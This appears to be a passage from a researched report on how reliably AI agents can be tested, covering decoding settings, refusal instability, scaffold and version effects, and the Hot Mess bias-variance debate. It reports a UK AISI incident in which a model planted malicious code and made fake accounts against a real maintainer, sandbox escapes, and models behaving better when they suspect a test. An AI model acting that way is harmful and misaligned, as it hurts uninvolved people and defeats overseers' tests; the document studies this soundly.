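These figures may not be measurements, however. Joshi and colleagues introduce the pattern in this table with the words "In our simulations" and describe the figures in a similar table on reasoning as "simulated values". The table also has no margins of error. It is safer to read it as an illustration of the argument than as evidence of the effect's size.

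Even if the figures are measurements, the comparison is uneven, because sampling fails a request if any of eight answers is harmful, while greedy decoding produces only one answer. On the 26 percent of requests that only sampling failed, anywhere from one to all eight of Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers may have been harmful. The rate of harmful answers for a single sample could therefore be as low as 3 percent or as high as 32 percent, and the greedy rate of 6 percent lies within that range. The table doesn't show whether this model is safer with greedy decoding or with sampling when it answers each request once.

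The method could not have shown sampling to be safer. Joshi and colleagues assume that a request with a harmful greedy answer will also produce a harmful sample, and in every row the eight-sample figure equals the greedy figure plus the requests for which only the samples were harmful. This is a reasonable approximation with eight samples. In context B, at least one of the eight would delete the backups 99.7 percent of the time. But a single sample would leave the backups alone 49 percent of the time, and the table does not reflect this.

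Joshi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models hide more risk. The share of failures that are hidden, shown in the last column, does rise steadily, but among five of the seven models it rises because visible failures fall from 30 percent to 3, while hidden failures stay between 25 and 27 points. Hidden failures are lower for the other two models, at 15 points for Phi-2 and 18 for Vicuna-7B.

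In one of their case studies, they chose a request with a harmless greedy answer and generated 16 samples, three of which were harmful. If the true rate is three in 16, a test with one sampled answer would also have missed the harm 81 percent of the time. A tester here needs more sampled answers per request, because greedy decoding on a reproducible server would return the same answer every time.

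Testing an agent with greedy decoding (temperature 0) shows how it behaves under greedy decoding. If an operator then deploys the agent at temperature 1, the test may miss failures that users will see. If the deployed agent also decodes greedily, failures that appear only under sampling are irrelevant to the exact prompt tested, but they may indicate failures on similar prompts where the same tendency is a little stronger.

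### Two studies of refusals

Two later studies of actual model outputs seem to disagree about how much sampling matters. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, the label varied across the five seeds for 7.8 percent of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1.

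In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,650 requests, about half of which a model should refuse. They generated a greedy answer to each request, then ten samples at each of three temperatures. When the greedy answer was harmless and not a refusal, 0.72 to 1.40 percent of the samples were harmful, depending on the model, even at a temperature of 2. They call this a low risk.

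These results are compatible because they describe different requests and different events. Larsen used only harmful requests, some of them close to the line between refusing and complying. The low figure from Howard and colleagues excludes every request that the model refused or answered harmfully under greedy decoding. The remaining requests are probably mostly ordinary ones, which are unlikely to get a harmful answer anyway.

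The studies also use different units. Larsen counts requests whose five answers don't all get the same label, while Howard and colleagues count individual answers. If each answer had a 4.2 percent chance of departing from the usual label, about 19 percent of requests would have at least one such answer among five. A label change also need not involve harm, since a move from full to partial refusal counts as one. Labels varied across the 20 answers for 24.9 percent of requests. This fell to 11.4 percent when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8 percent when it was counted as full compliance.

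Howard and colleagues also have a figure that is closer to Larsen's. Among requests that a model refused greedily, they counted how many got at least one coherent answer other than a refusal in ten samples. Across the seven models, this was 3 to 17 percent at temperature 1 and 14.5 to 38 percent at temperature 2. The studies have two models in common:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
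| Larsen: labels differ within five answers, temperature 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| Larsen: labels differ within five answers, temperature 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| Howard and colleagues: greedy refusal, but a non-refusal in ten samples, temperature 1 | 3.2% | 17.2% |
| Howard and colleagues: greedy refusal, but a non-refusal in ten samples, temperature 2 | 15.6% | 25.1% |
| Howard and colleagues: harmless greedy answer, share of samples harmful, temperature 2 | 1.40% | 1.15% |

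The two studies' results at temperature 1 are fairly close for Qwen2.5-7B but not for Llama-3.1-8B. One likely reason is that Howard and colleagues removed improbable tokens before sampling, using a method that adapts to how spread out the probabilities are, while Larsen left every token available. The requests and graders also differed. "Temperature 1" alone does not specify how a model was sampled, so a failure rate measured at one provider's settings may not carry over to another's.

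Larsen's figure for temperature zero includes some noise from the grader. Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical answers to 154 requests, but the grader, Claude, which was sampling at temperature 1, labeled nine of those sets inconsistently. At least nine of the model's 81 label changes at temperature zero therefore came from the grader. Most of the rest probably reflect numerical nondeterminism, since only 17.6 percent of the model's greedy answers were identical across all five runs. Reproducible arithmetic would eliminate the model's share of these changes. The model would then treat each borderline request the same way every time, which for some requests would mean always complying.

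The borderline requests were concentrated in the copyrighted-text category. For 89 percent of requests in that category, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable.

Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent, even though the labels varied most there. This is only weak evidence that sampling is safer, because Larsen suspects that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to be useful. But it does show that an operator can't infer a system's failure rate from its consistency.

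Larsen also calculated how many answers per request a tester needs. For Llama-3.1-8B, one greedy answer matched the majority label of five greedy answers on 98.7 percent of requests, so Larsen considers one enough at temperature 0. At temperature 1, a single answer matched the majority of five on 90.3 percent. The 98.7 percent figure means that one greedy answer predicts other greedy answers well, but it does not measure how well a greedy answer predicts sampled ones.

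Howard and colleagues propose combining greedy decoding with sampling. The server first generates a few tokens greedily. If they look like the start of a refusal, it finishes the refusal greedily and returns it. Otherwise, it discards them and samples an answer as usual. At temperature 2, this raised the share of greedily refused prompts that were still refused from 91.9 to 98.3 percent, and it made other answers only 2 to 4 percent slower. The greedy tokens occasionally differed when the server reused stored results, so the method would benefit from reproducible arithmetic.

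If a similar check could recognize the safe choice in the backup example, it would prevent all the deletions in context A. In context B, where the greedy choice is to delete, the agent would then sample and still delete the backups 51 percent of the time. Howard and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for refusals, where their method adds no protection if the greedy answer already complies with a harmful request.

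## How far do test results carry over to new situations?

An operator who has made the sampler and the arithmetic deterministic can find out what an agent does with any one input by trying it. Once deployed, however, the agent keeps receiving inputs that nobody has tried. Users phrase requests in new ways, the scaffold gets new tools, the provider replaces the model, and the agent deals with real files and people instead of those in a test. These changes can affect an agent's behavior much more than sampling does.

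### Rewording the instruction

Much of the research on this problem goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), in which Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of test questions, such as spacing, separators and capital letters. The accuracy of Llama-2-13B, a model of that time, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. An agent has some protection that this model lacked, because it can read the result of a tool call and correct a misunderstanding, but it may already have deleted something by then. Rabanser and colleagues include robustness to rewording among their reliability scores for agents.

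In *Lost in Simulation*, replacing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by about nine points. Both customers wanted the same things but wrote different messages, so the change gives a rough idea of how much wording can matter to an agent. Wording may not explain the whole gap, since one customer may volunteer a detail that the other leaves out.

A tester has to rule out chance before attributing a difference in results to wording. Suppose an agent cleans up a folder correctly in 8 of 10 runs with one phrasing and in 5 of 10 with another. The difference is 30 points, but its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.5 × 0.5/10), or about 20 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 100 runs per phrasing and the same success rates, the standard error falls to 6.4 points, and the wording almost certainly matters. With greedy decoding and reproducible arithmetic,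 one run per phrasing is enough, but a tiny shift in probability can completely reverse the agent's behavior, as in the backup example.

An agent should ignore a change in wording only if the meaning stays the same. An agent that deletes the old backups whether the user writes "delete the old backups" or "list the old backups" is consistent, but wrong in the second case. A test made up only of paraphrases would not expose this fault, because every paraphrase calls for the same action.

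### Different tools and data

The coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues shows that the scaffold can have a large effect on an agent's success rate. At the recommended temperature, Devstral-2's success rate was 28.6 percentage points lower with the R2E-Gym scaffold than with nano-agent. That difference was about 19 times the larger of the two standard deviations between rounds.

No fixed correction would convert nano-agent results into R2E-Gym results, because changing the scaffold affects models differently. Qwen3-32B scored 7.5 points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent. Comparisons between models don't carry over either, since Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in nano-agent but by only half a point in R2E-Gym. The scaffolds differ in both prompts and tools, so these figures don't show which matters more.

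Tools also determine which harmful actions an agent can complete. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target, and they recorded whether the model instead tried to plant harmful code in an outsider's software.

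OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never reached that stage in 500 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did in 300. These results have different implications because the models apparently stopped for different reasons. In its written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. An operator can remove such an obstacle without noticing, for instance by giving the agent an account it previously couldn't create. The reasons are only indicative, since many runs contained a mixture of them. UK AISI acknowledges a related gap in its alignment tests, which might miss a capable model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success.

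### A new model version

A newer version of a model can behave very differently in the same kind of test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. The model used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

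The change can also go the other way. In the 100 exercises run by Järviniemi and colleagues, the shares of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider were:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
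| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

OpenAI's figures rose with each version. Anthropic's rose from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5, then fell to 1 percent or less. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's one-million-token limit before the planned end. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater ability may partly explain the increases, since a more capable model can get past obstacles that stopped its predecessor.

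A general safety rating would not have predicted the jump from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and better than that of nearly all earlier Claude models, but also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. An overall rating combines many kinds of situations, so two models can have similar overall ratings and still behave very differently in one kind of situation.

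A model's name does not always identify which version produced an answer. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters. Pogorelec explains that when those filters block a request, Anthropic returns an answer from Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and from Opus 5 for biology. One run of an agent built on Fable could therefore contain steps from two models. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so the update also changed how often an Opus model answers instead.

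### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, a UK AISI test affected people who had no part in it. The institute tests hacking ability under conditions its *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive, with internet access and some safety filters off. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's count of 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of its 43 runs.

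The most serious case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), was an attack on a real software project. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The attempt failed, and UK AISI knows of no harm. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated.

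Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this run to test whether better information would have stopped the attack. The scaffold had been replacing the run's history with summaries, which used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The team summarized the run up to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, and replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real.

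The team let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access made up the tool results, so the replay could not hurt anyone. The team ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added information, from none to all 16 pieces. They counted an attack as continuing if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

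The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The explicit prohibition worked far better than the facts that justified it, but not reliably. With only 25 runs, the true rate of continuing despite the prohibition could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. The prohibition might also work better in the user's instructions, where an operator would normally put it, than in a summary.

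Several other models also continued the attack, including some that almost never started one in the simulated exercises. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver harmful code in 1 of 300 exercises, and GPT-5.5 in none of 500, yet both often continued the attack in the replay. Unlike the exercises, the replay counted preparation alone and started each model in the middle of an attack. Testing an agent only from a clean history would therefore miss how it behaves after forty bad steps.

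### Why a model's answers are weak evidence of its conduct

The replay shows that asking agents what they would do is a poor way to test them, though it takes little effort. Järviniemi and colleagues compared answers and actions for seven models. All except Mythos 5, which needed some of the added information first, consistently answered that continuing would harm a real person. Of these six, Opus 5.5 never continued the attack and the other five often did, so a tester could not tell from their answers which of them would attack.

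One reason is that models answer questions and carry out tasks in response to different prompts. Asking whether an attack would hurt a real person brings up harm, while a long hacking task keeps the model focused on the target. Among the runs where models continued the attack, between 11 and 57 percent included explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model.

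The answers also depend on the wording and timing of the question. When the team asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in only three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. They also interrupted Mythos 5 after every turn to ask about the maintainer, and found a change they would have missed by asking only before the run. As the task went on, the model answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

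Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. Training meant to make a model behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Training may also have favored reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. In support of this, they compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument from the models' answers, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers also keep such files in their projects.

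Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. But the team had no access to training details, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its actions. In Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5, measurements of the model's internal activity indicate that, during reckless or destructive actions, it represents these actions as breaking the rules. A model may therefore pass a questionnaire that tests whether it can recognize forbidden actions and still take them.

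### When a model suspects a test

A test can overstate the danger a model poses if the model treats its surroundings as simulated and acts more freely than it would towards real people. It can also understate the danger, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual.

In the simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89 percent of runs, which makes its rate of 32 percent hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a check on whether it would stay within its limits, in only 2 percent of runs. But it identified such a test 45 percent of the time when asked afterwards what the exercise was for.

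Anthropic's later models suspected an alignment test much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall in the attack rate, from 60 percent to almost zero, comes from better conduct in general and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on this point.

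The problem grew with Mythos 5.2, which voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also looked for suspicion in the model's internal activity, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the company's documentation. In an automated audit, readings of this activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's runs, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

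A simple calculation shows why the missing estimate matters. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a its failure rate in those runs and b its failure rate in the others. The test measures

r = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If the model hardly ever suspects a test in real use, its failure rate there will be close to b, the rate in test runs where it suspected nothing, rather than r, the rate across all test runs. From the test alone, we can conclude only that b is at most r / (1 − s), where s is the share of runs in which the model suspected a test. This maximum applies if every failure came from an unsuspecting run. If r is 3 percent, b could be as high as 5.3 percent when the model suspects a test in 43 percent of runs, and as high as 30 percent when it suspects one in 90 percent.

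Testers can try to measure b directly by counting only the runs in which the model shows no suspicion. If it shows suspicion in 90 percent of 300 runs, 30 remain. The scenarios in those 30 runs may also be unusual, since they did not arouse suspicion. And a model does not always state its suspicion, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5, so it may have been suspicious in some of the 30 as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

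Models can also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from the one at UK AISI, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The initial scan found signs of internet access in only about 9 million of those transcripts, so dividing the four cases by 481 million would not give a failure rate.

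After these disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from very low to low. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that models treated their situation as a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic. They recommend that testers count harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.

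## Are agents' failures random or systematic, and can they be foreseen?

Rerunning a failed task will probably succeed if an unlucky token sent the agent to the wrong web page, but it will fail again if the agent misreads the instruction every time. In statistics, bias is the part of an error that repeats on every run, and variance is the part that changes from run to run.

### Splitting an error in two

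Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times. The options are A, B, C and D, and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, and average them over all the runs. The squared distance from this average to the correct answer is the squared bias. The variance is the average squared distance from the single answers to their own average. Together they make up the whole error:

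error = bias² + variance

If the model answers A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, its average answer is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). The correct answer is A, or (1, 0, 0, 0), so the squared bias is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The variance is 0.32, and the total error is 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.40, so variance accounts for 80 percent of the error.

| Answers over many runs (A is correct) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
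|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| B 80%, A 20% | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| A 80%, B 20% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |
| A, B, C and D 25% each | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

The model that usually answers A and the one that usually answers B have the same variance. Variance makes up a larger share of the first model's error only because that model has so little bias.

The share of error due to variance is easier to interpret when a run can only pass or fail. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so the share is p. Over a set of tasks, the share is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run would have succeeded on a fresh attempt at the same task. It cannot exceed the agent's overall success rate, so a weak agent's failures must be mostly systematic.

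Rare failures count almost entirely as variance. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in 3 percent of runs, variance accounts for 97 percent of the error.

### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study how models' errors change as tasks get longer and models get larger. They call the variance share error-incoherence and define it for a set of questions as

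error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

where both sums run over the questions. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means that its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

In the summer of 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all far weaker than today's best models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), as well as questions about their own attitudes, for instance to being shut down. They also tried to fix software issues from SWE-bench Verified, and the team recorded which unit tests each run passed.

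The team collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set. The variance on those two tests therefore includes the effects of both changing the prompt and sampling.

On most of the multiple-choice questions, the team measured error with logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances. The two measures showed similar trends, but their values are not comparable. A model that guesses at random among four options has a variance share of 50 percent by the squared-distance measure in my table. By the logarithmic measure, its share would be about 93 percent if the model named one letter per run.

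### Longer runs and larger models

The team sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. In every setting, the variance share was higher for questions with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, the share rose with the number of actions, most steeply for o3-mini and least steeply for o4-mini, which started from a higher level.

Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, the team split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the variance share was much higher in the longer one. Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4.

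*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the result within questions. A short argument may justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can make a plausible case for several. The pattern would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. Alternatively, a model may reason for longer because it is already wavering between answers. In both cases, length would still be a useful warning sign, but cutting the reasoning short would not make the model more consistent.

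If longer tasks simply had lower success rates, the share of error due to variance would go down, because an agent that always fails a task has no variance on it. The result is therefore not trivial, contrary to a commenter on LessWrong who argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that mistakes are variance.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. The variance share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the team describes the rise as noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the Llama 3 models showed no rise on MMLU, even on the hardest questions.

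The team's other evidence on size comes from an artificial task and a survey. In the artificial task, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. However, the networks used greedy decoding, and the variance was measured across 4,096 different starting points, so it doesn't show the variation an operator would see when repeating one task. In the survey, people ranked animals, organizations, AI models and famous humans by intelligence or by coherence. The entities that some people ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by others. Only eleven people did the ranking, and they gave their impressions, which don't measure AI models' behavior.

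### A share of error, not an amount

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model has become less erratic. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and its successor has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06. The variance share rises from 25 to 75 percent, although the new model varies less and its total error is a fifth as large.

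One of RobertM's central complaints in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) was that readers would take the paper's original term, "incoherence", in its everyday sense. By the paper's definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a superb model is extremely incoherent if its few remaining errors are random. RobertM also thought the paper summarized its results on model size selectively, since the variance share stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments.

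In a reply under the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The team now uses "error-incoherence" and, in its revised blog post, describes the relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent".

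Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologized for the hasty blog post but defended the paper. The reply on model size was that two of the three main comparisons show the share rising with intelligence, but those two are the survey and the artificial task, so they add little to the evidence from language models themselves. The reply is more convincing on the choice of measure. AI companies already work hard to reduce the total number of errors, so it is reasonable to ask separately what the remaining errors will look like.

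### How often would a failed agent fail again?

The Hot Mess paper presents its SWE-bench results mainly as trends. Other studies described earlier can be used to estimate the variance share for whole tasks, and therefore how often a failed run would have succeeded on another attempt.

For the GAIA and FRAMES tests by Mustahsan and colleagues, the calculation is short. If p is the average success rate, the variance of single pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p). The part that lies between runs of the same task is 1 − ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. Dividing by the failure rate, 1 − p, gives

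variance share of error = p × (1 − ICC)

For the coding agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, the proportion of tasks with mixed results in five attempts gives a range for the average of v = p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. The chance of mixed results on a task is 5v − 5v², and v is never above 0.25, so the average v must lie between a fifth of the observed proportion and a little over a quarter of it. The baseline agent in the REFLEX paper attempted 100 tasks twice. It failed 21 times across the two rounds, and in 15 of these cases it succeeded at the same task in the other round.

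| Agent and test | Success rate | Chance that a failed run would have succeeded on another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA Level 1 | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, GAIA Level 3 | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-5, GAIA Level 1 | 62% | 14% |
| GPT-5, GAIA Level 3 | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77% | 39% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, coding | 34% | 11–15% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, coding | 64% | 15–20% |
| REFLEX baseline agent | 90% | 71% |

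Most of these agents' failures were systematic, even though every agent varied from run to run. In six of the eight rows, at least four out of five failures would have happened again. Some of the GAIA and FRAMES failures may be systematic only because of the 120-second time limit. The REFLEX figure is based on only 21 failures.

The agents with the highest success rates had the largest share of random failures. This agrees with the idea that variance accounts for more of the errors in better models, but it is partly arithmetic, because the random share of failures cannot exceed the success rate. If an agent solves 7 percent of its tasks, at most 7 percent of its failures can be random. An agent that solves 90 percent could have mostly random failures, but it may still fail the same tenth of its tasks every time.

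Failures are easier to forecast when they are likely to repeat. GPT-5 failed 38 percent of its attempts at GAIA Level 1, but an observer who had seen it fail a question once could estimate an 86 percent chance that it would fail that question again. Such a forecast requires no access to the model, but it works only for tasks that somebody has already tried.

### Would a dangerous failure look random?

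Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In the blog post's example, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The researchers still worry about goals that developers train into a model by mistake, for instance by rewarding the wrong thing. Such goals would be a form of bias, and they think their own tasks contained little of it.

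The inference from exam questions to power plants has several steps, and some of them are weak. The tasks had known correct answers, which the method requires, and they gave models no reason to break a rule. They couldn't reveal a consistent bad aim because they offered no opportunity to pursue one. RobertM adds that a model hiding its aims would behave well during the measurement. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model would count as biased because it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody wanted. That fits the definition, but a tester could measure the bias only when the model acts on its aims.

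Whether a failure counts as bias or variance also depends on how the tester describes the outcome. Suppose an agent gets around a blocked permission in every run, but borrows a password in one, edits a settings file in the next and creates a new account in another. The failure is mostly variance if the tester records the method, but pure bias if the tester records only whether the agent got around the block. A commenter on RobertM's post made a related point about games such as poker, where the best strategy is often to randomize, so varied moves can serve a single purpose.

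In the UK AISI experiments with Claude Mythos 5, the model's behavior also depended heavily on the starting point. It was far from certain that the model would attack in a given simulated exercise, but when Järviniemi and colleagues restarted it in the middle of an attack, it continued in every run, even with all the added evidence that its victim was real. A sequence of events can therefore begin partly by chance and then continue without visible variation. The researchers chose this one incident because it was serious, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is, but it is a counterexample to the idea that long runs make harmful conduct erratic.

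*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), another LessWrong post, argues that the variance share lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, never look for the information that would have stopped it, or know everything relevant and still make the wrong choice. The post proposes repeating the information just before the decision, then giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for more. Any remaining failures would come from the model's values.

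The post predicts that lost information will explain most cases but reports no experiment. The replay of Mythos 5 came close to the first of these tests, since it gave the model the facts about the victim right before it acted. The model continued the attack anyway, so missing information was not the main problem, at least in this case.

The dispute over aims matters less to an operator than to someone forecasting superintelligence. A deletion that happens in 3 percent of runs destroys the same data whether it comes from a slip or from an aim that the agent pursues only occasionally. The cause matters afterwards, because a slip is unlikely to recur on the next run, while an agent pursuing an aim may hide the deletion or try again.

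### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the broadest measurements of whether agents are becoming more dependable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted the 165 validation tasks of GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.

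Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, made a fifth of tool calls fail, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then searched the records for broken rules and harmful errors.

Accuracy rose steadily over these two years of releases. The overall reliability score, an average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, even among the newest models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled failed tool calls and changed formats well, but rewording the task still clearly reduced accuracy for several models, especially on GAIA.

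Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide catastrophic failures by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time.

Differences in sampling settings could hide an improvement in consistency among the newer models. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, but six of the 15 models are reasoning models, which ran at their providers' default settings. Five of those six date from 2025 or later, so some of the newer models may have been sampling while the older ones decoded greedily. The effect may be small, since greedy decoding did not steady the scores of the coding agents described earlier.

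Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Another likely reason is that a model also gets a perfect outcome consistency score on a task it always fails, so its score can fall if it starts to solve the task some of the time.

### Does the agent know when it has failed?

Rabanser and colleagues define predictability as how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. It combines two properties, calibration and discrimination. To measure calibration, they group results with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a discrimination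 score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. The first always reports 70 percent confidence. The second reports 95 percent when it has succeeded and 85 percent when it has failed:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after a success | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence after a failure | 70% | 85% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
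| Brier-based score | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the 30 failures. An operator can catch all of the second agent's failures by checking every result rated below 90 percent, even though that agent is badly overconfident.

The Brier-based score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall measure of predictability because it reflects both properties. The two agents in this example get nearly the same score, so an operator who wants to know which results to check should look at discrimination separately.

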